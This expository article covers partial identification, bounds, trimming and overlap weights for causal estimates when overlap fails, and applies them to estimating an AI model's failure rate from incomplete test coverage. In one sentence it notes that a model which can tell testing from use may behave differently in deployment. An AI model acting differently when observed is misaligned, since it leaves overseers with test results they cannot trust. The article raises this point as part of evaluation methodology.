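# Partial identification and extrapolation when overlap fails

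## What overlap means and what is lost without it

Overlap, also called positivity or common support, holds when every kind of case in the target population (the cases a claim is about) had a non-zero chance of appearing in the data under the condition of interest. A drug trial that enrolled only adults lacks overlap for a claim about all patients, because no child could have taken part. When overlap fails, researchers can't settle the claim even with unlimited data of the same kind, because several different answers would fit that data.

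When overlap fails, an analyst can report the full range of answers that the data and stated assumptions allow. Economists call this partial identification, and Charles Manski did much to develop it from the late 1980s on. Another option is to limit the claim to the cases the data cover. A third is to extrapolate by adding an assumption that links the unseen cases to the seen ones. Most of the theory comes from epidemiology and economics, but the problem also arises when developers test a machine-learning model on some inputs and users send it others. A claim about the model's overall failure rate covers both sets of inputs.

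### Potential outcomes and the adjustment formula

A causal claim compares what would happen to the same cases under two conditions. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, explains this with an invented prenatal programme. Half the hospitals in the data run the programme, and 2.3 of every 1,000 newborns there die. In the other half, the figure is 2.6. The difference of 0.3 is between two different groups of hospitals, but the causal question is how mortality across all the hospitals would differ if every one of them ran the programme rather than none.

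Let A = 1 for a hospital that runs the programme and A = 0 for one that does not, and let Y be a hospital's mortality. Each hospital has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the programme and Y(0) without it, but only one of them happens. The goal is to estimate the average effect E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], where E is the mean over all hospitals. A quantity defined exactly, including the population it refers to, is called an estimand.

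Identifying the estimand from the records requires assumptions. Consistency means that the recorded mortality of a hospital with the programme equals its Y(1). This can fail if some hospitals ran the programme badly and the claim concerns the programme run well. Exchangeability means that, among hospitals with the same recorded characteristics X (here just hospital type), running the programme is unrelated to what mortality would be with or without it. Comparing hospitals of the same type matters because tertiary hospitals (large referral centres with specialist care) tend to have better outcomes. If they also take up the programme more readily, a raw comparison will overstate its benefit, since those hospitals would have had better outcomes anyway.

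The propensity score π(x) is the probability that a hospital with characteristics x runs the programme. Overlap requires 0 < π(x) < 1 for every x that occurs in the target population. Given all of this, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, turn the unobservable mean into an observable one in three steps, with each sum running over the values of x:

E[Y(1)] = Σ E[Y(1) | X = x] · P(X = x)

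= Σ E[Y(1) | A = 1, X = x] · P(X = x)

= Σ E[Y | A = 1, X = x] · P(X = x)

The first line splits the overall mean by hospital type. The second uses the hospitals that run the programme to represent all hospitals of their type, which exchangeability permits. The third replaces the potential outcome with the recorded one, by consistency, and gives the standard adjustment formula, also known as the g-formula. We could learn every term in this formula from a large enough dataset, so the overall mean is identifiable. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as identifiable if one can write it as a function of the distribution of the observed data, given the assumptions.

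### Where the formula breaks

The second step works only if some hospitals of type x run the programme. By the definition of a conditional mean,

E[Y | A = 1, X = x] = E[A·Y | X = x] / π(x).

Where π(x) = 0, no hospital of that type has A = 1, so the numerator and denominator are both zero and the fraction is undefined. The formula for E[Y(0)] has 1 − π(x) in the denominator, so it is undefined where π(x) = 1.

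A better formula would not solve this. The programme might halve mortality in non-tertiary hospitals, or it might double it. If no such hospital ever runs the programme and everything else is the same, the records will be identical in both cases. Any method that uses only the records will then give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong in at least one.

Labrecque's example then covers this case. Mortality in tertiary hospitals is 2.3 with or without the programme. In non-tertiary hospitals it is 2.9 without the programme, and the table lists their mortality with it as "NA" because none of them runs it. A regression that adjusts for hospital type still returns an effect of 0, which appears to apply to all hospitals, but Labrecque points out that it describes only the tertiary ones.

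If the hospitals are all the same size, the two types average to the raw figures of 2.3 and 2.6 only if a quarter of the hospitals are non-tertiary. Let m be the unknown mortality of these non-tertiary hospitals under the programme. The tertiary hospitals contribute nothing to the average effect, so it is 0.25 × (m − 2.9) deaths per 1,000 births. An answer of 0 therefore amounts to assuming that m = 2.9. If m were 1.9, the programme would save one newborn in every 4,000, but this would not show up in the regression output.

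The same error can occur in real analyses. *Impact of methodological choices in comparative effectiveness studies* compares two multiple sclerosis drugs, natalizumab and fingolimod, under a range of analytic choices. One variant included patients from the years before fingolimod was available, whose chance of receiving it was zero. Its result differed more from the main analysis than that of any other variant. Because the comparison uses one dataset and one pair of drugs, we can infer little from it about how large the error usually is.

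### Structural and practical violations

If only tertiary hospitals have the equipment that the programme needs, then π(x) is exactly zero for the others, and the violation is structural. The violation is practical if any hospital could run the programme, but the dataset includes very few non-tertiary hospitals and none of those did. In that case, π(x) is positive for non-tertiary hospitals, but small enough that none in the sample ran it. More data will eventually repair a practical violation but not a structural one.

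Zivich and colleagues link the two kinds of violation to different problems. Only structural violations prevent identification, which means that unlimited data plus the assumptions would determine the quantity of interest. Practical violations affect estimation, making it harder to approximate that quantity from a finite sample. A common estimator weights each recorded outcome by 1/π(x), so a hospital whose chance of running the programme was 0.01 counts as a hundred hospitals, and one odd result there can greatly change the estimate. For this reason, *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes plain overlap from strict overlap, in which π(x) stays between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Plain overlap is enough for identification, but the usual guarantees for flexible estimators require strict overlap, which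 becomes harder to satisfy as the number of recorded characteristics grows.

Often we can't tell from the data which kind of violation has occurred. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in which one subgroup has fifteen members, all of whom took the action under study. The table could have come from a population in which members of the subgroup cannot avoid the action. It could also have come from one in which they avoid it with probability 0.01. Zivich and colleagues call the lack of anyone who avoided it bad luck in that case, although it would happen in about 86% of samples of fifteen. Choosing between the two populations takes knowledge from outside the table.

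It can also be unclear whether a violation is structural. Doctors occasionally give penicillin to patients with a known allergy to it, so the probability of treatment isn't strictly zero, but Zivich and colleagues still count this as a structural violation. Whether anyone would want the comparison at all is a medical question.

Where the gap lies also matters. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, use the example of thrombectomy, the mechanical removal of a clot after a stroke. If by chance no treated patient is between 70 and 73 but others are younger and older, the gap is internal, and they accept cautious interpolation across it. If the gap is at the edge of the data, they consider extrapolation risky and would rather restrict the sample. They are more critical of extrapolation when the gap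 is structural. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke generally do not get clot-dissolving drugs, and Churilov and colleagues describe an adjusted comparison that includes those patients anyway as "extrapolating into emptiness".

### The two-part decomposition

When overlap fails for some cases, it usually still holds for others, and an analyst can keep the two apart:

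E[Y(1)] = P(π(X) > 0) · E[Y(1) | π(X) > 0] + P(π(X) = 0) · E[Y(1) | π(X) = 0]

The adjustment formula identifies the first product. In the second product, the data give the weight, P(π(X) = 0), which is the share of cases without overlap, but not the mean outcome among those cases. In the hospital example, the weight is a quarter and the unknown mean is m.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, use a more general version. An average effect has two missing means, that of Y(1) where π(x) = 0 and that of Y(0) where π(x) = 1. They also raise the cutoff from zero to a threshold c, so cases with a propensity score of c or less count as unidentified even if their true chance of treatment is positive. This gives up some information that the data hold in principle, but the identified part no longer depends on cases with enormous weights.

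When overlap fails, an analyst can let the missing mean take any logically possible value, link it to the identified part through an assumption, or drop the affected cases. Dropping them, which statisticians call trimming, changes the estimand.

### Testing as a treatment

The decomposition also applies to a trained model if we replace "receives the treatment" with "gets tested". Medical statisticians already treat entry into a study the same way. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) assumes that every kind of patient in the target population had a positive probability of joining the trial. If some kinds of patients could not have joined, researchers must again either make further assumptions or narrow the population.

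Overlap assumptions also appear in AI evaluation. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) estimates how people would rate a system's outputs when only some raters finish the job. Its propensity score is the probability that a rating is completed, given the rater and the content, and the paper assumes that this probability is never zero. It also assumes that every kind of rater and content in the target population could have appeared in the source data. Crowdworkers often opt out of rating highly sensitive material, so the propensity score may well be lowest for the content that safety evaluators most want rated.

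| | Hospital example | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Case | a hospital | an input the model meets in use |
| X | hospital type | recorded features of the input |
| A = 1 | runs the programme | enters the test set |
| Y | mortality | failure, from 0 to 1 |
| π(x) | chance of running the programme | chance of entering the test set |
| Estimand | average effect | mean failure rate over all inputs in use |

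For a single output, Y is 1 if the model fails and 0 if it doesn't. Many models answer the same input differently from run to run, and then Y can be the model's probability of failing on that input. The estimand is a single mean, not a comparison between two conditions, so overlap requires only π(x) > 0, and π(x) can equal 1 for inputs that testers are certain to try.

The consistency and exchangeability assumptions also have counterparts. Consistency now means that the model behaves the same way on an input in testing as it does in use. A model that can distinguish testing from use may violate it, however many inputs the testers try. Exchangeability fails if testers choose prompts because they suspect the model will fail on them, and X does not capture that suspicion.

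If testers instead choose questions by a fixed rule based on recorded features, exchangeability holds automatically. *A First Course in Causal Inference* makes this point about treatments that depend on a cut-off. Once X is known, the treatment is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. But π(x) is then 0 or 1 at every x, so overlap fails. For example, if a test suite includes every English question and no Welsh ones, hidden motives can't have biased the choice of questions, but testers learn nothing about performance on Welsh questions.

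Two difficulties are greater for models than for hospitals. The first is deciding which inputs count as the same kind. Almost no long prompt occurs twice, so if each exact text is its own kind, a finite test set covers practically nothing. Any statement about coverage therefore depends on a coarser description (language, topic, length, the tools available) and on assuming that the tested prompts of each kind represent the rest.

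The other is the target population. Future users' inputs don't exist yet, so they can't be listed the way a register lists hospitals. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) warns that writing down a probability distribution over inputs does not establish that future interactions will follow it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises the same concern and requires the tested cases to have the distribution and the support (the set of possible inputs) that the later claim assumes. In its example, a legal tool's results on questions that come with the text supplied don't carry over to requests for which the tool must find the text itself.

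More testing of the same kind won't fix any of this, because it improves estimation but not identification. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated judge that favours long answers. Without unbiased human ratings to compare against, judging more examples only makes the biased estimate more precise.

### Coverage by training and coverage by testing

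"The model has seen inputs like this" can mean two things. Coverage by training means such inputs were in the training data, so the loss (the error score that training reduces) constrained the model's behaviour on them. Coverage by testing means somebody ran the finished model on such inputs and recorded what it did.

Training on a kind of input pushes the model towards certain behaviour there but doesn't guarantee it. The loss is an average over an enormous number of examples, so a rare kind of input can contribute so little that the model keeps failing on it with almost no penalty. Testers can also run a model on inputs quite unlike anything in its training data and directly observe what it does.

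An input belongs to the identified part of the decomposition if its kind was tested and to the unidentified part if it was not, regardless of whether the training data contained similar inputs. Training coverage can still be a reason to believe something about the missing mean, but such a belief is an extrapolation assumption. It links the outcome on untested inputs to the outcome on tested ones, and the test results cannot confirm it.

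### A running example

Suppose a model's tests cover 90% of the inputs it will receive in use. Its failure rate on those inputs is 0.02, measured over enough trials that sampling error is negligible. The other 10% are of kinds that the testing process could never produce, so the violation of overlap is structural. Suppose also that there is an agreed measure of distance between inputs. Each uncovered input is at distance 0.2 from the nearest tested input, where the failure rate is also 0.02.

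What is the overall failure rate? Write θ for it and m for the unknown mean failure rate on the uncovered inputs. Then

θ = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × m = 0.018 + 0.1m.

A developer who simply reports 0.02 has assumed that m = 0.02, just as the hospital regression assumed 2.9. The assumption may be reasonable, because the nearest tested inputs fail at that rate, but the tests would have come out the same for any other value of m.

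## Bounds that assume only the range of the outcome

A mortality rate or failure rate must lie between 0 and 1. This limits how much a missing mean can change the overall result. Manski argues that an analyst should report the resulting interval before making stronger assumptions.

### Why start with the weakest assumptions

Manski starts with what the data imply given only how researchers collected them. The analyst then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each one narrows the interval. In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski justifies this with a "law of decreasing credibility" from his 2003 book: "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." When one assumption implies another, the law follows from logic, because the stronger assumption can't be more probable than the weaker one. The law is less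 useful when neither implies the other, because it is unclear which is stronger.

The best argument for these bounds is that analysts who disagree about the missing outcomes must still accept them. Suppose one analyst believes that the prenatal programme would work well in non-tertiary hospitals, and another believes that it would do nothing there. They will get different point estimates from identical records, and a reader who sees only the estimates can't tell that the whole difference comes from an assumption. If the best decision is the same at either end of the interval between the bounds, the analysts don't need to settle their disagreement; otherwise, they know which missing quantity to investigate.

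Manski calls point estimates that rest on strong, unsupported assumptions "incredible certitude" and warns that planning based on them can also harm society. The planner chooses the policy that would be best if the assumptions held, but that policy may be bad if they don't.

### Bounds without exchangeability or overlap

As Susmann and colleagues recount, James Robins in 1989 and Manski in 1990 independently derived bounds on an average effect that require neither exchangeability nor overlap. Let p be the share of cases that received the treatment, r₁ their mean recorded outcome and r₀ the mean recorded outcome of the others. Then

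E[Y(1)] = p·r₁ + (1 − p)·E[Y(1) | A = 0]

E[Y(0)] = (1 − p)·r₀ + p·E[Y(0) | A = 1]

The data give everything here except the two conditional means on the right, each of which lies between 0 and 1. The average effect is smallest if the missing mean in the first line is 0 and the one in the second line is 1. It is largest if these are reversed:

lower bound = p·r₁ − (1 − p)·r₀ − p

upper bound = p·r₁ − (1 − p)·r₀ + (1 − p)

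The width of the bounds is (1 − p) + p = 1 whatever the data, where p is the share treated. Without data, the effect could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the data halve the range. If half the patients receive a drug, and 60% of them recover compared with 40% of the others, the bounds on the drug's effect are −0.4 and 0.6.

These bounds always include zero, because the lower bound, −p(1 − r₁) − (1 − p)r₀, can't be positive and the upper bound, p·r₁ + (1 − p)(1 − r₀), can't be negative. The data contain only one of each case's two potential outcomes, and the other could always be identical to it, which would mean the treatment had no effect on anyone. Without a further assumption, no dataset of this kind can establish that a treatment helps or that it harms.

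### Bounds that keep exchangeability

Often overlap fails for a few kinds of case while exchangeability remains plausible. Susmann and colleagues keep exchangeability and consistency, and use the range of the outcome only where the propensity score is too extreme. They begin by splitting each mean at a cutoff c between 0 and ½:

E[Y(1)] = E[Y(1)·1(π > c)] + E[Y(1) | π ≤ c]·P(π ≤ c)

E[Y(0)] = E[Y(0)·1(π < 1 − c)] + E[Y(0) | π ≥ 1 − c]·P(π ≥ 1 − c)

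Here 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term on each line involves only cases that had a reasonable chance of the condition in question, so the adjustment formula identifies it. Write μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) for the mean recorded outcomes of treated and untreated cases with characteristics x. The difference between the two identified terms is

ψ(c) = E[μ₁(X)·1(π > c) − μ₀(X)·1(π < 1 − c)]

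Setting each remaining conditional mean to 0 or 1 then gives the bounds:

ψ(c) − P(π ≥ 1 − c) ≤ E[Y(1) − Y(0)] ≤ ψ(c) + P(π ≤ c)

The interval's width is P(π ≤ c) + P(π ≥ 1 − c), the share of cases without adequate overlap. The interval lies above zero if ψ(c) is greater than P(π ≥ 1 − c), and below zero if ψ(c) is less than −P(π ≤ c). If every case were certain to be treated or certain not to be, the width would be 1, as in the Manski and Robins bounds.

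Suppose that ψ(c) is 0.12, that 5% of patients always receive the treatment and that 3% never do. For the 5%, the outcome without treatment is missing. If it would have been 1 for all of them, the effect falls by 0.05. For the 3%, the outcome with treatment is missing, and if it would have been 1 for all of them, the effect rises by 0.03. The average effect therefore lies in [0.07, 0.15], so the treatment raises the mean outcome even in the worst case.

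ψ(c) includes both the effect among patients with overlap and the recorded outcomes of the other patients, who each contribute only one side of the treated-versus-untreated comparison. In this example, the effect among the 92% with overlap might be 0.10, which contributes 0.092. If the always-treated have a mean outcome of 0.8, they add 0.04, and if the never-treated have a mean of 0.4, they subtract 0.012. The total is 0.12. An analyst who dropped the 8% without overlap would report 0.10, which is the effect in a different population.

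### Choosing the cutoff

A lower cutoff leaves fewer cases to the worst-case calculation, which narrows the bounds. But it also includes cases with tiny propensity scores, whose large weights make ψ(c) hard to estimate. Susmann and colleagues derive a limit on the width of the confidence interval. Apart from a term for smoothing, the sampling error in this limit grows with √(1 + 1/(2c)), which is about 3 at c = 0.05 and about 22 at c = 0.001. The bounds jump when a case crosses the cutoff, which makes their sampling error hard to calculate, so Susmann and colleagues replace the jump with a gradual change, chosen so that the smoothed interval always contains the original one.

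The method widens all the intervals enough that they hold jointly, so that analysts can't cheat by trying many cutoffs and reporting only the narrowest interval. With 162 combinations of cutoff and smoothing, the multiplier on the standard error rose only from the usual 1.96 to about 2.1.

The gain is largest when many propensity scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose the share of cases with π below t shrinks like tᵏ as t approaches zero. The variance of an estimator that weights by 1/π depends on the mean of 1/π, which is infinite when k is below 1. Susmann and colleagues call this very weak overlap. The efficiency bound for the average effect, which is the smallest variance per observation that any regular estimator can reach in large samples, is then infinite, even though unlimited data would identify the effect. The efficiency bound for the smoothed bounds is finite at any fixed c above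 zero, because no weight can exceed 1/c.

When k is above 1, the ordinary confidence interval is narrower in large enough samples, because it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) while the interval from the bounds shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−k/(2k+1)). At any given sample size, though, the interval from the bounds is narrower for some values of k just above 1.

### Evidence from simulations and a heart procedure

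Susmann and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with severe practical violations of overlap and a true effect of about 0.227. They compared it with a standard doubly robust estimator, which combines models of the outcome and the propensity score and remains consistent if either model is correct. The results below come from 5,000 datasets at each sample size. Power is the proportion of datasets in which the 95% interval excluded zero.

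| | Bounds, n = 100 | Doubly robust, n = 100 | Bounds, n = 1,000 | Doubly robust, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean width | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| Median width | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Power | 0.34 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Intervals containing the true effect | 98.6% | 94.1% | 98.4% | 95.9% |

At n = 100, the bounds had less power than the doubly robust intervals. At n = 1,000, the typical widths were almost equal, but many of the doubly robust intervals covered the whole range from −1 to 1. The mean width of the doubly robust intervals rose with sample size because larger samples more often include a case with an enormous weight. Susmann and colleagues also report a comparison restricted to datasets with at least one weight above 100. In those datasets, the bounds had a power of 0.49 at n = 100, compared with 0.03 for the doubly robust intervals, but the restriction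 selects datasets on which the doubly robust method does badly. Both methods used correctly specified models in this simulation, which analysts can't count on with real data.

The main application uses records of 5,735 critically ill patients in the United States. Doctors gave 2,184 of them right heart catheterization within 24 hours of admission, passing a tube into the heart to measure how well it was working. The outcome is survival at 30 days, and the analysis adjusts for 72 variables. The doubly robust interval ran from −1 to 1. The narrowest interval from the bounds was (−0.10, −0.03), or 3 to 10 fewer survivors per hundred patients. The bounds worked well because few patients had extreme propensity scores.

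This result still depends on exchangeability. If doctors catheterized patients who looked sicker in ways that the 72 variables don't record, the procedure would appear harmful even if it were harmless. The non-overlap bounds don't account for this bias.

Across six datasets, including this one, the doubly robust interval covered the entire range in three, while the bounds stayed informative. The two methods gave similar widths in two others, and the bounds were wider in the sixth, at 0.74 against 0.64. One of the three datasets where the doubly robust interval failed was STAR, a randomised experiment on class sizes. The extreme scores there probably reflect the fitted model rather than pupils who could never have joined one of the classes, so STAR is weak evidence about structural violations.

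### Pooling information across similar cases

Estimating a propensity score is difficult when few cases share the same characteristics. *Bounding Treatment Effects by Pooling Limited Information across Observations* (Lee and Weidner, 2021) avoids the need for an accurate estimate. Suppose we want an upper bound on the mean outcome under treatment for two patients with identical characteristics. If only one got the treatment, we use that patient's outcome for both. If both did, we use their average outcome, and if neither did, we use 1.

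The Manski bounds do not pool patients, so when each patient has probability π of treatment, the worst-case value enters with probability 1 − π. When patients are pooled in pairs, it enters with probability (1 − π)². At π = 0.3, the probability falls from 0.70 without pooling to 0.49 with pairs and 0.34 with groups of three. At π = 0, pooling makes no difference.

Lee and Weidner also let the researcher supply a guess at π, which changes how much weight each outcome gets. The bounds are valid on average no matter how wrong the guess is. A correct guess makes the upper and lower bounds equal, but a bad one can make the bounds wider than Manski's.

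Lee and Weidner apply this to the same catheterization data, but estimate the effect only among patients who had the procedure. No two patients match on all 72 variables, so they sort patients into clusters of about ten similar patients. Without pooling, the bounds are about [−0.66, 0.31]. Pooling up to three patients at a time, with the overall treated share as the guess, gives [−0.077, −0.039] and a 95% confidence interval of [−0.117, −0.006]. With a more cautious guess of zero, every confidence interval they report includes zero. Clustering also assumes that patients in a cluster are similar enough to stand in for one another. With clusters of about five, the estimated lower bound was above the upper bound, which Lee and Weidner read as a possible sign of bias.

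Susmann and colleagues write that this method relaxes the consistency assumption, and that under standard consistency its bounds reduce to Manski's uninformative ones. This seems to be wrong as a general claim. Lee and Weidner define the recorded outcome as the potential outcome under the treatment received, which is the standard assumption, and still get much narrower bounds. Their bounds do reduce to Manski's when no two cases share the same characteristics, which happens with continuous variables unless the analyst groups similar cases.

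The two methods also agree more than the dispute suggests. With unlimited data on every kind of case, choosing the best guess for each kind would identify the mean wherever π is positive and leave the worst-case value wherever π is zero, which gives the non-overlap bounds with c = 0. Lee and Weidner add a way to approach these bounds from small groups.

### The bounds for a tested model

For the model whose tests cover 90% of the inputs it will receive, the failure rate is θ = 0.018 + 0.1m, where m is the mean failure rate on uncovered inputs. Since m lies between 0 and 1, θ lies in [0.018, 0.118]. The width of this interval, 0.1, equals the share of inputs that are uncovered, because m is the only unknown mean.

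The upper bound therefore cannot be lower than the uncovered share. To show by this method that a model fails on fewer than one input in a thousand, testers would have to leave less than a thousandth of its use uncovered, even if the model passed every test. The method suits claims about ordinary error rates much better than claims about very rare failures.

The interval also assumes that tested and untested prompts of the same kind are exchangeable. Without that assumption, the missing part includes every untested prompt, and the bounds widen to nearly [0, 1].

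Finally, the outcome must have known limits. A failure rate lies between 0 and 1, but the financial cost of a failure may have no upper limit, and then the upper bound on the average cost is infinite.

### Adding sampling error

So far we have assumed that the failure rate on covered inputs is known exactly. If we estimated it from 10,000 independent tests, each end of the interval would have a standard error of about 0.0013. A confidence interval should then extend a little beyond both ends.

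In 2004, Guido Imbens and Manski worked out how far to extend the estimated bounds to allow for sampling error. Their interval contains the true value, rather than the whole range of possible values, with 95% probability. When the two bounds are far apart, the true value can't be close to both, so sampling error can make the interval miss it on only one side. Extending each bound by about 1.64 standard errors is then enough, and this number rises towards 1.96 as the bounds get closer together. In this example, the interval is [0.016, 0.120]. Ten times as many tests would reduce its width only from 0.104 to 0.101, because almost all of the width comes from the uncovered inputs.

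*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) uses this procedure to estimate how reviews would change under a different rule for assigning papers to reviewers. Its outcomes include reviewers' ratings of their own expertise and confidence. When the new rule would make an assignment for which the old rule left no data, the analysis sets the missing rating first to the lowest value on the questionnaire's scale and then to the highest.

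### Acting on an interval

A developer deciding whether to release the model doesn't need a point estimate, so an interval as wide as [0.018, 0.118] may still be useful. Suppose the alternative is to keep an older model that is known to fail on 8% of the same inputs.

The maximin rule selects the option with the best worst case. The new model's failure rate could be as high as 0.118, which is worse than the old model's 0.08, so the developer keeps the old model. Minimax regret instead compares how much worse each option could turn out than the best one available. Releasing the new model could raise the failure rate by 0.118 − 0.08 = 0.038, and keeping the old one could miss a reduction of 0.08 − 0.018 = 0.062, so this rule favours release. With these two options, minimax regret favours the new model whenever the old one's failure rate is above 0.068, the midpoint of the interval, while maximin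 favours it only when that rate is above 0.118.

If the developer can split traffic at random, the minimax-regret choice is to send 62% of inputs to the new model. The largest possible regret is then about 0.024, lower than if either model received every input.

Maximin depends only on the worst case, so it will reject a new model that is very probably better if the uncovered share is large enough. Minimax regret can change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose a third model would fail at a rate of 0.10 if m = 0 and 0.01 if m = 1, with rates in between for other values of m. The largest regrets are then 0.108 for the new model, 0.070 for the old one and 0.082 for the third, so the rule now ranks the old model above the new one.

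Neither rule accounts for how plausible the values of m are. A developer may find it absurd that a model that fails on 2% of tested inputs would fail on all the others. The developer may well be right, but this is an additional assumption, and under Manski's approach the developer must state it. One way to do so is to assume bounded variation, which *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) attributes to Manski and John Pepper. The analyst assumes that the mean outcomes of two groups differ by at most some amount δ, rather than that they are equal. Lipschitz bounds extend this by letting the permitted difference grow with the distance between inputs.

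If m is within δ = 0.1 of the tested rate of 0.02, it is at most 0.12, and θ lies in [0.018, 0.030]. Both decision rules then favour release. The upper bound falls by 0.088 entirely because of the choice of δ, which the test results can't confirm.

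## Changing the question to one the data can answer

A developer who finds the interval [0.018, 0.118] too wide, and has no good grounds for a limit like δ = 0.1, can make a smaller claim. Analysts in medicine and economics often replace the original estimand with one that their data identify, either by leaving out the cases without overlap or by studying a milder change in treatment.

### The case for a narrower question

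A precise answer about the people the data cover can be more useful than a vague answer about everyone, or than a precise-looking answer about everyone that a regression model produces by extrapolating to a region without data. In *Moving the Goalposts*, Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2006) point out that researchers already make this trade-off in randomised experiments, accepting participants who are often unlike the population of interest in return for a comparison they can trust.

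The narrower question may also be the one somebody has to decide. If doctors never give a drug to certain patients and have no plans to start, its effect on those patients has no bearing on practice. Evidence is more useful for patients whose doctors disagree about whether to use the drug. The full population in a dataset may not deserve special attention either. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2014) cites Paul Rosenbaum's remark that the people in a data source often don't form a natural population, so there is no compelling reason to average over all of them.

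Crump and colleagues illustrate the problem with data that Robert LaLonde assembled in 1986 to study a job-training programme. In the year before the programme, the 185 trainees had earned about $1,500 on average, while the 2,490 people in the comparison group, drawn from a general household survey, had earned about $19,100. An average effect over all 2,675 people is mostly the effect of training on steady earners who would never enrol. Restricting the analysis to the 312 people with adequate overlap reduced the calculated variance by a factor of 160,000. That comparison is a little unfair, because most researchers who use these data want the effect on the trainees. The variance was 60% lower than that of a standard estimate of that effect.

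### Trimming

Trimming removes cases whose propensity score is too close to 0 or 1. With a cutoff c, the estimand becomes

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | c ≤ π(X) ≤ 1 − c].

Crump, Hotz and colleagues (2009), in *Dealing with limited overlap in estimation of average treatment effects*, choose the retained group that gives the most precise estimate. Suppose that individual outcomes have the same variance σ² in every group. Among n patients with propensity score π, about nπ receive the treatment and n(1 − π) don't, so the difference between their mean outcomes has variance

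σ²/(nπ) + σ²/(n(1 − π)) = (σ²/n) · 1/(π(1 − π)).

Write k for the last factor, 1/(π(1 − π)). It is 4 at π = 0.5, about 11 at π = 0.1 and about 101 at π = 0.01. If an analyst starts with n patients and keeps a set A containing a share q of them, the variance of the estimated average effect is

(σ²/n) · E[k | A] / q.

Dropping patients with a large k reduces the mean in the numerator, but it also reduces q. On balance, a few more patients improve precision only if their k is less than twice the mean k of those already in the set. The best cutoff therefore solves

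1/(c(1 − c)) = 2 · E[k | c ≤ π(X) ≤ 1 − c].

If no patient's k exceeds twice the overall mean, the analyst keeps everyone. The calculation uses patients' characteristics and treatments but not their outcomes, so an analyst can't use it to pick the subgroup with the most favorable result.

The best cutoff depends on how the propensity scores are distributed, but Crump and colleagues found that keeping scores between 0.1 and 0.9 works nearly as well in many cases. In the 2006 calculations, which covered a range of beta distributions, this rule never gave a variance more than 4% above the minimum. The rule can do worse when one treatment is rare. In an example by Li and colleagues, one group is 20 times the size of the other, which pushes most scores towards one end, and trimming at 0.1 increases the variance by a third.

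The result can also depend heavily on the cutoff. Li and colleagues compared health spending by White and Hispanic adults in the United States who were similar on 29 recorded characteristics. The estimated gap was $512 with no trimming, $446 with a cutoff of 0.01 and $1,247 with a cutoff of 0.05. These figures describe different populations, so they could all be right. A reader who sees only one won't know how much the cutoff mattered.

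### Overlap weights

Li and colleagues avoid a cutoff by counting people less as their propensity scores approach 0 or 1. Each treated person gets a weight of 1 − π(x), and each untreated person gets π(x). Among people with characteristics x, a share π(x) receive the treatment, so their total weight is proportional to π(x)(1 − π(x)). The untreated have the same total, which makes the two groups comparable. The estimand is

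E[π(X)(1 − π(X)) · τ(X)] / E[π(X)(1 − π(X))],

where τ(x) is the average effect among people with characteristics x. People with a score of 0.5 count most, and people with a score of 0 or 1 don't count at all.

Other targets fit the same formula. Replacing π(1 − π) with 1 gives the average effect for everyone, replacing it with π gives the effect on the treated, and replacing it with an indicator for 0.1 < π < 0.9 gives the trimmed effect. Under the same equal-variance assumption, Li and colleagues show that π(1 − π) gives the smallest large-sample variance of any choice. If the analyst estimates π by logistic regression, the weights for π(1 − π) also make the two groups' weighted means exactly equal for every characteristic in the regression.

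No overlap weight can exceed 1, whereas inverse-probability weights have no upper limit. When Li and colleagues compared the spending of White and Asian adults using inverse-probability weights, one Asian woman with a very high body mass index carried almost a third of the total weight of 1,522 Asian respondents. The largest share with overlap weights was 0.08%. In the heart catheterization data, estimated 30-day survival was 6.5 percentage points lower among catheterized patients with overlap weights (standard error 1.3) and 5.9 points lower with inverse-probability weights (standard error 2.5).

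Crump and colleagues derived the same weights in 2006 but treated the weighted population as a statistical convenience. Li and colleagues argue that it matters in its own right, because it consists mainly of patients who could plausibly receive either treatment. Doctors call this uncertainty equipoise, and ethical trials require it.

### Incremental interventions

Instead of changing the population, an analyst can change the policy under study. The usual average effect compares treating everyone with treating no one. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, instead considers what would happen if everyone's odds of treatment changed by the same factor δ. (This δ is unrelated to the limit on differences between groups used earlier.) The new propensity score is

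q(x) = δπ(x) / (δπ(x) + 1 − π(x)).

With δ = 1.5, a patient's 50% chance of treatment would become 60%, and a 5% chance would become 7.3%. A chance of 0 stays at 0, because the numerator is 0, and a chance of 1 stays at 1.

This is why the method needs no overlap. Under the new policy, the mean outcome is

E[q(X)μ₁(X) + (1 − q(X))μ₀(X)],

where μ₁(x) and μ₀(x) are again the mean recorded outcomes with and without treatment. Wherever π(x) = 0, the data can't reveal the mean outcome under treatment, but the formula multiplies it by zero. The method still requires consistency and exchangeability.

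It also works well under practical violations of overlap. To estimate the new mean, an analyst can weight each treated patient's outcome by q/π, which equals δ/(δπ + 1 − π). When δ is above 1, this weight can't exceed δ, so with δ = 2 nobody counts as more than two people, however unlikely their treatment was.

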